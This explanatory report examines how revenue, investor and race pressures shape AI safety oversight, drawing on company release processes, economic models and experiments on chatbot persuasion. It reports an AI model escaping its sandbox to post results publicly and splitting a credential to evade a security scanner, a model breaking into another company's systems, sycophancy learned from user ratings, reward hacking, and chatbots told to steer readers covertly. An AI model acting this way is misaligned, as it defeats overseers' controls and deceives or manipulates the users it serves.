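# How commercial product incentives affect the safety oversight of AI systems

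## How an AI product is released and who can stop it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also sell it, and they mostly decide for themselves when a new system is safe enough to sell. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes its rival Claude, are two of the largest. Each trains models, the programs that produce a chatbot's answers, and earns money when people and businesses use them. Each also has safety oversight, meaning the tests, reviews and people with authority to delay, change or stop the release or use of an AI system on safety grounds. Commercial pressure is any push from revenue, growth, investors or rivals that could affect a decision about such a system. Following one chatbot update from training to launch is the easiest way to see where this pressure can act.

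### From training to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes how the company releases ChatGPT updates. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. It covers what each step measures but not how staff are paid, so the claims below about their incentives are inferences from those measures.

An update to an OpenAI model starts as several small changes, which engineers test separately and then combine into a single candidate. They take a base model, which has already learned from a large amount of text, and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model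 Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave.

Training on user feedback means adjusting a model to produce more of the answers that users rate highly, for example with a thumbs-up. This can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so makes answers less accurate or harms users' interests. In an invented example, a user submits a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for user rating, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 1.0. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.68. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70. This can happen even if nobody in the company wants flattery. The researchers who set the weights presumably succeed when their candidate beats the version already on sale, and user ratings are part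 of that comparison.

OpenAI then runs automated tests of the candidate model's mathematics, coding and conversation, and uses the results as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced model designers also talk with the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", to find faults that the automated tests don't detect.

The developer next tests the model for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour before release, a step called pre-deployment evaluation. In early 2025 the tests that could block a ChatGPT launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Safety testers have different incentives from the researchers, because a missed danger counts against them more than a lost week of sales, but both groups work for the same executives.

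The most capable models face a further check under a safety framework, a company's published rules on which risks it tests for and which safeguards must be in place before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release if it could enable such harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at this level for the first time. *Path to Astra*, which announced the decision, reports that with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework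 applies to a new or updated product with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that earlier safeguards do not already address. Even for a chatbot that many people use every day, an update that changes only its manner will normally fall outside the framework.

A candidate version that has passed its safety checks goes to a small number of users in an A/B test, a trial in which the company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in thumbs-up ratings is probably due to the version. OpenAI looks at ratings, users' preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Software companies commonly measure use by retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month, and product managers tend to be responsible for such measures. An A/B test is good evidence of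 what users did and liked during the trial, but it can easily miss harm that builds up over months or affects people other than the users.

A release gate is a point before launch at which a named person or body can refuse to release a model. For models under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and can do so without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI has also given the board's safety committee power to delay a release until a model meets safety criteria, according to *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* on the Dutch technology site Tweakers.

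Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead with a release, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors. The board and the Trust need to approve the release only if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. The company's founders also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

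At both companies, the person with the final say on safety also answers to investors for growth. That person still sometimes blocks a release. In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model fell short of safety standards, Business Today reported in *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

After launch, the company monitors how people use the model and can still change its behavior. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before the user's conversation begins. A bank might use one to limit a help-desk chatbot to questions about accounts. In April 2025, OpenAI used one to reduce the flattery in a model update before restoring the older version.

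### Where the money comes from

AI companies have four main sources of money, and each favours a somewhat different behaviour in users.

Subscriptions depend on people returning often enough to keep paying. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, so OpenAI gains both from keeping subscribers and from persuading free users to pay.

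Businesses mostly pay for AI by the amount they use. Usage fees make up most of Anthropic's revenue, under what the company calls a "pay-for-intelligence" model, and its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus* in the Financial Express. A prospectus is the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public. Anthropic earns more as customers hand over more and longer tasks. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends roughly $900. Business customers also punish some failures, such as leaked data or a ruined project, because these cost them money, but they have much less reason to punish harm to outsiders. Anthropic also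 counts on people who like Claude at home to press for it at work.

OpenAI introduced advertising on ChatGPT in 2026, and within two months it was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, The Daily Upside reported in *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. Advertisers pay for attention and purchases, so they gain when users stay longer and reveal what they might buy, whether or not the extra time benefits the users. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

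OpenAI and Anthropic still need investors, who pay for expected growth. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* in The Straits Times. Anthropic came closer to breaking even but had committed to spending enormous sums on computing power. Those costs are largely fixed while its revenue rises and falls with use, so slower growth could leave it short of cash, as NDTV Profit described in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

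A month of extra testing before a release delays the new product, and the revenue from it, by a month. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage, and hence its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier, as Wang and Soni reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Safety work also uses computing power that could train or run models. Constantin, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, and told investors that the returns on such spending were unclear.

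Commercial pressure is likely to be strongest in a product-led organisation, where measured product use, retention and revenue determine most priorities. Even there, it does not determine every decision. The Indian Express noted that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for Claude was climbing.

### The case for iterative deployment

Defenders of frequent releases argue that they can make AI systems safer. Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing systems in steps and learning from real use how to make them safer. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so some faults will appear only in use. It says it is better to find them while access is limited and the company can still pause or reverse the release. It also argues that gradual change gives people and institutions time to adapt.

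OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that the company let some of its staff use. The model then behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. It was told to post some results only to an internal Slack channel, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another task, it split an access credential in two to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to keep track of instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can halt the model. When engineers replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It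 then restored limited access.

The example is good evidence for small, closely watched trials. It is weaker evidence for launching to hundreds of millions of people, because a company may learn of a fault only after it has harmed many of them. Even the small trial had effects that OpenAI could not reverse. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub entry, but other participants in a public contest had already copied the method.

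The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* makes the objection from the users' side. It quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that some abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". A defender of iterative deployment can answer that holding the model back would only postpone the discovery. Much then depends on how many people get the first version, whether they know they are part of a trial, and whether the company would withdraw a product that sells well. Iterative deployment also suits any firm that earns more with each release, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a company chooses it out of belief in the approach or because it is convenient.

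### Four ways oversight can weaken

Commercial pressure can wear down oversight without anyone abolishing it. It can do so in four ways, and later sections use this list:

1. Less time to test. Managers fix a launch date and testers get a week for work that used to take a month. Automated tests can make up some of the loss, and OpenAI's framework relies on them for a faster pace of releases, with slower expert studies to check them.
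2. Fewer risks tested. A danger has no test of its own, or has one that cannot block a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.
3. A warning overruled. Someone raises a concern and the person in charge releases the product anyway, as OpenAI did that month when some expert testers felt that the update was slightly off.
4. A rule rewritten. The company changes its framework so that a release which would once have broken the rules now complies.

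A rewritten rule is the hardest of these to judge, because companies change their frameworks often, and sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. In one of them it doubled the interval between rounds of testing to six months, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Companies also tighten their rules. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework and had paused some training after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

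### Why the evidence is hard to read

The companies hold most of the records, including test results, planned and actual launch dates, and messages between testers and managers. In their frameworks, they promise to publish findings but allow themselves to redact passages, for reasons that include protecting intellectual property.

Outside assessors see more than the public does, but not everything. OpenAI admitted staff from four organisations in November 2026, after its chief executive had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that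 it expected to deepen the arrangement. One of the four, Apollo Research, cannot publish what it learns from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Even commercial figures can be misleading. Business Today reported that in 2026 investors put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, when it was about $50 billion, because they used a counting method that suited Anthropic.

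Even with full access to the files, outsiders would find little evidence of avoided harm. If a company delays a model by a month and nothing goes wrong, the delay may have prevented an accident, or there may have been no accident to prevent. A rushed launch with no apparent harm is just as ambiguous. Outsiders mostly know about failures too visible to deny and acts of restraint that a company had reason to announce. The number of other warnings that managers heeded or ignored is unknown, so nobody can calculate how often commercial pressure overrides safety concerns.

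## What economic theory predicts about safety spending

Economic theory can show when a profit-seeking company will spend too little on safety, but it can't replace the missing data on how often warnings are overruled. Researchers have worked out when this underspending occurs for staff inside a company, rivals racing towards the same invention, and a supplier that sells AI to other businesses. They disagree on whether competition makes products safer.

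### Rewards for what is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a school can test basic skills but can't easily test curiosity or creative thinking. If it pays teachers by test scores, they will probably spend more time on what the tests cover and less on the rest.

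In the simplest version, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, α, for each unit of measured output. The worker puts some effort into the unmeasured task even without a bonus, because people don't dislike all work. The bonus that leaves the two sides best off together is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

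B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The C terms describe how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome for the worker. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the employer loses for each extra unit of measured effort, so the numerator is the net value of that extra unit. The denominator grows with the worker's dislike of risk, r, and with the random error in the measurement, σ², because a bonus based on a noisy measurement makes pay uncertain.

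Suppose the worker doesn't mind risk, so the denominator is 1. An extra unit of measured effort is worth 1 to the employer and takes half a unit away from the unmeasured task. If the unmeasured task is also worth 1 per unit, the best bonus is 0.5. If it is worth 2 per unit, the best bonus is zero, even though the employer values the measured work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if a worker can move attention freely between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus. The worker then has no reason to favour either task and will follow instructions, whereas any bonus would draw all the worker's attention to the measured task.

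Some evidence from ordinary firms fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronics industry, where the difficulty of measuring each salesperson's results was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. The theory predicts lower commissions for employees than for agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom did not study software companies, so applying this result to retention and safety is an inference. A company can measure retention within weeks using an A/B test, but good safety work often prevents accidents, which is harder to measure. If the same managers are responsible for both, and their rewards depend heavily on retention, the theory predicts that they will pay less attention to safety. It predicts much less distortion if they earn a flat salary, but outsiders know little about how AI companies pay the people who make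 these decisions.

Budgets can have the same effect as bonuses. In *My First Guest Post*, a commentary on online platforms, Bellack says safety teams tend to lose out on funding because they can't express their work in the targets that matter to executives. There is no standard for what counts as "safe enough", so warnings about fraud or harassment sound like any other team's request for money. Bellack points to the social network X, which cut its trust and safety team by 30–50% under Elon Musk. Usage shrank but the platform survived, so other executives could conclude that they can also spend less. This is one practitioner's view, and it concerns platforms, not AI developers.

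The theory also suggests remedies. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, then offer strong bonuses only to the first. A separate safety team applies this idea, although it still depends on whoever sets its budget. An employer can also forbid what it can't discourage through bonuses, for example with a release gate. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) adds a third option for companies whose boards care about social and environmental results as well as profit. The board can reward profit strongly if it appoints a chief executive who already cares more than the board does about the results that are hard to measure. This works only while the board can recognise such people and wants to keep them.

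The same reasoning may apply to AI models themselves. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats a model as the worker and its developer as the employer. Training scores can measure only part of what the developer wants, so the model shifts its effort towards that part. In the previous section's invented business plan, for example, giving user ratings more weight made flattery the highest-scoring answer.

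### Rivals who trade safety for speed

The analysis so far has assumed that the company can choose its own pace. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines what happens when it has rivals. The paper models a race to build the first transformative AI, not monthly updates to a chatbot, and assumes that the first team to finish gets the prize.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

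The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if it wins, so this costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

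s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Adding rivals raises this risk because each team becomes less likely to win and so gives less weight to what would happen if it won with an unsafe system, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues then gave the teams more information. The table shows the risk of disaster their formulas give when µ = 2 and e = 1.

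| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. In a close race, it therefore takes almost no precautions. Lower enmity makes disaster much less likely. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, halving e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

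Adding teams doesn't always make the race more dangerous. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, the weakest teams are the only ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, which complicates the earlier finding about information. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but have more reason to hurry when they discover they are close. The paper also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

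Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a related result for today's leading AI companies, which compete for commercial leadership but share the risk of a catastrophe. In an illustrative calculation, three racing companies get through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule limiting how much they devote to research would extend it to 69 months. Adding companies makes each of them race harder. But Gan found that they would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, because learning that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to hurry, whereas sharing every discovery means that hurrying can't put it ahead.

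Gan applied the calculation to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. The Accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan calculates that it doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from going faster as before.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants in a game have much less at stake than executives do, so this is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

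The percentages in the race model also need caution, because nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry and the model leaves out customers, reputation and law. Real companies sometimes withhold a release even while rivals press ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims, but antitrust law limits how far competing companies can do this.

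### Customers who pay for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, brings customers back into the analysis. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, which build it into their services. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money, but it might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency would then lose reputation or pay a penalty. In the main version of Tsoy's economic model, the provider bears none of these losses directly.

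The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to collect for training. Each business then bargains with it over an access fee, decides whether to add safety data of its own, and chooses how much to sell. A business's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/n^β

In this formula, n is the amount of useful safety data the chatbot is trained on. The first term, a, is the cost that would remain with perfect training. The second term is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent. Its size depends on b, and β determines how quickly it falls as n grows. Tsoy takes this form from research on how AI errors decline as training data grows.

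With b = 1 and β = 0.5, the accident cost per sale is 1/√100, or 0.10, when the firm has 100 pieces of data. Having 400 pieces halves the cost to 0.05. Halving it again would take 1,600 pieces, so each further halving requires more data than the last.

Suppose that the businesses together make 16,000 sales, that these costs are in dollars, and that each piece of data costs the provider $1. Going from 100 to 400 pieces costs the provider $300 and saves the businesses $800, so the provider and the businesses together gain $500. Together they do best if the provider stops at exactly 400, where one more piece saves about as much as it costs. But if the provider can recover only an eighth of the savings through higher fees, it would spend that $300 and get back $100. It would do best to stop at 100. A provider that keeps half the savings would stop at about 252.

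This example leaves out the businesses' own data and how they compete, but Tsoy finds the same problem in the full model. The provider's share of the gain is φMq*/B, which is always below 1. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, Mq* is roughly the amount each business sells, and B depends on how the provider charges. Under a flat subscription, the share is φ. Under usage fees it is smaller, because they raise the cost of every sale and discourage use. Tsoy therefore expects a provider that charges subscriptions to invest more in safety. This prediction is unfavorable to companies that rely on usage fees, such as Anthropic, but it concerns subscriptions for businesses, not the monthly plans that individuals buy.

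The businesses would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, since its data helps all of them. But each bargains alone, and none wants to pay for a benefit that its competitors also receive. They may add data themselves to make up the shortfall. The final products can then be as safe as before, but several businesses pay separately for work that the provider could have done once.

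Making the provider legally responsible for accidents may not increase investment in safety. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the businesses to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and investment doesn't change. New liability does encourage more safety work when data can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly makes the product less profitable, and everyone invests less.

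### Why the models disagree about competition

In Tsoy's model of a market, competition leads businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents, for example, has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, competition usually leads teams to spend less on safety.

Part of the disagreement comes from who bears the losses from an accident. A travel agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes, so it has a direct reason to prevent them. In the race, a disaster destroys the prize for everyone, and only the winner's precautions affect whether one happens, so a careful team that loses is not protected by its own precautions.

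Safety spending also depends on how much the winner gains over the loser. A travel agency that falls slightly behind loses some sales but stays in business, whereas a team that falls slightly behind in an AI race loses the whole race, and when e = 1 it gets nothing even if the winner's AI is safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest between two countries in which the size of the winner's advantage can vary, and argues that self-interest alone could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence rather than a rush to build it.

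The two models also differ in who competes. Armstrong and colleagues model rival developers, while Tsoy models rival businesses that are customers of a single developer. In an informal extension with several developers, Tsoy finds that their rivalry lowers access fees but leaves safety investment about the same. Competition among customers reduces their profits and therefore the return on safety data, so total safety can fall as more businesses enter the market. It rises again once there are so many businesses that the developer's shared investment provides most of the safety.

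Tsoy's results apply to everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the market would be a poor guide to safety spending on them, since no travel agency could pay damages for thousands of deaths. The race model is closer to those cases. Neither model fits a chatbot that flatters its subscribers, because no business customer is there to demand better safety data, and the company may lose nothing as long as its users enjoy the flattery.

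### How a weak rule can backfire

If the market provides too little safety, a government might set a minimum. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed that this can make products less safe when the minimum is low and applies only to the company at the end of the supply chain.

In one economic analysis, a developer builds a general AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The developer brings safety up to a level x at a cost of x². The specialist raises it to a final level y at a cost of (y − x)². The product then earns revenue equal to y, which the two companies share.

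With an equal split and no regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50. If the government requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49, the developer can spend nothing on safety because the specialist must do all the work to comply. The developer's revenue falls slightly and its safety costs disappear, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A weaker rule can reduce safety further. Under the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 gives a final level of 0.38. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer does better by spending as before, and the rule has no effect.

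Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in this way for any split that gives both companies part of the revenue. They also find that regulating both companies can prevent this. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final level doubles from 0.50 to 1 and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to invest more without the rule, but neither could trust the other to keep an agreement. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, provided it also binds their partners.

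Tsoy studied similar rules and found that they did not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. These costs determine how a customer responds when the developer does less to make the product safe. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the customer is a specialist that normally adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so when the developer cuts back, the final product becomes less safe until it reaches the legal minimum. In Tsoy's model, businesses aim for a fixed total level of safety and collect more data to replace whatever the provider leaves out. A minimum below that total changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer, although a very strict one could lead businesses not to use AI or drive the provider out of the market.

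A weak rule is therefore more dangerous when customers can't fix the problems the developer neglects. A travel agency can probably train a chatbot to stop giving legal advice about cancellations, but it would have far more trouble finding and removing a dangerous ability that the developer never tested for.

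## Experiments on how AI persuades people

Customers can push a company towards safer products only if they notice when a product works against them. A persuasive AI product changes what people buy, believe or do, or how long they keep using it, by design or as a result of its training. Researchers have tested whether people notice this by randomly giving them different versions of a chatbot, then comparing what they chose, believed or intended to do. Because of the random assignment, these experiments are good evidence that a chatbot can have such effects. They are weaker evidence about products on sale, because the researchers usually told the chatbot what to promote.

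### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books it showed and secretly marked them as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse for the reader than the others. People who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

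One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups described what they wanted to a chatbot, which showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The first and mildest chatbot put the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's descriptions. The second had a system prompt telling it to steer people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to admit this. The third persuaded just as hard, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". The fourth had to persuade so subtly that nobody would suspect it.

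| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

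Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap could easily be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models.

The effect therefore came from a few lines in a system prompt. Any business that builds on a model can write such lines without retraining it, and evaluating the model alone before deployment would not reveal them. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks.

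Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the chatbots described each book. The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly and often explained why a book suited this particular reader. They attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly in a line or two. They rarely made up claims outright. Participants were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot had talked down the alternatives. This is a correlation, because each chatbot picked its own tactics, and something about some conversations may have both led the chatbot to hedge more and made the participant easier to persuade.

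### Strong persuasion or hidden persuasion

The detection score measures whether participants noticed any bias and could then say which books the chatbot had favoured. Those who noticed no bias scored zero. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of participants noticed bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the score of 17.9%. The score was low mainly because most participants noticed no bias.

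A chatbot that hides its aim has to give up some of its influence, because persuasion worked largely through a contrast that readers can see. One book got a long, enthusiastic pitch and the other four got much less. The openly persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. The covert one, which the researchers had told to keep its descriptions similar in length, wrote 29 more. It also tailored its pitch to the reader less often and gave fewer warnings about rival books. Differences in tactics and wording account statistically for over 90% of the gap in influence between the two versions.

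Open persuasion gained 34.4 points over the chatbot that merely listed the sponsored book first, and covert persuasion gained 13.8 points, about 40% as much. The share of people who noticed bias in the covert version was not statistically different from the share who reported it when the chatbot wasn't persuading them. A company that expects little trouble if customers catch it would do better with open persuasion, while one that fears exposure would accept fewer sales and use covert persuasion, which outsiders would find hardest to detect.

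After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for $1. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced participants, since people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money more often.

That may be right, but the experiment was a weak test of it. The books cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book, so few can have cared much about their choice. The catalogue also came from lists of readers' favourite books, so a randomly sponsored title was seldom bad. Customers might be far less satisfied if a seller promoted a poor product with a high margin.

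The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the openly persuaded group, the share keeping the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%, a net loss of about one keeper in seven. The share fell by about the same amount in the covert and labelled groups and barely changed in the search group. People evidently disliked learning that a chatbot had steered them, but most who had kept their book still did so. If real customers react the same way, a company would lose only a few sales if they found out, at least where the product is cheap and harmless.

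The experiment measures what chatbots could do for an advertiser, not how advertising works in the chatbots that already carry it. Some features of the design could make the results too high. Participants shopped once, for a free book, and had no reason to distrust the seller. In both versions that hid the sponsorship, the system prompt also included an assurance that users had consented to deception, without which a model might have refused or held back. Other features could make the results too low. A real advertiser would match products to people instead of sponsoring them at random, and a chatbot that someone consults every day has longer to earn their trust.

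### Political arguments and accuracy

A company might also make a model more persuasive through training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a chatbot instructed to move them towards a set position, and then rated the statement again. The researchers measured the chatbot's effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

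The average persuasive conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the shift from those conversations remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the adjustment of a model after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, which the researchers assumed was the same size. Giving models personal details about the participant added less than half a point on average.

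Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models to persuade. Teaching them to copy about 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect. A reward model, which is a second model trained here on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view, worked better. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that large companies had already post-trained gained only about 0.6 points.

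The method needs only a record of conversations and a measure of success. This experiment used change of opinion as the measure, but a company could use purchases or subscription renewals, which it already records. Nobody tried this in the experiment, so the method's effect on sales is unknown.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared eight, including instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values and simply to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the simple instruction to be persuasive. Across the different versions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

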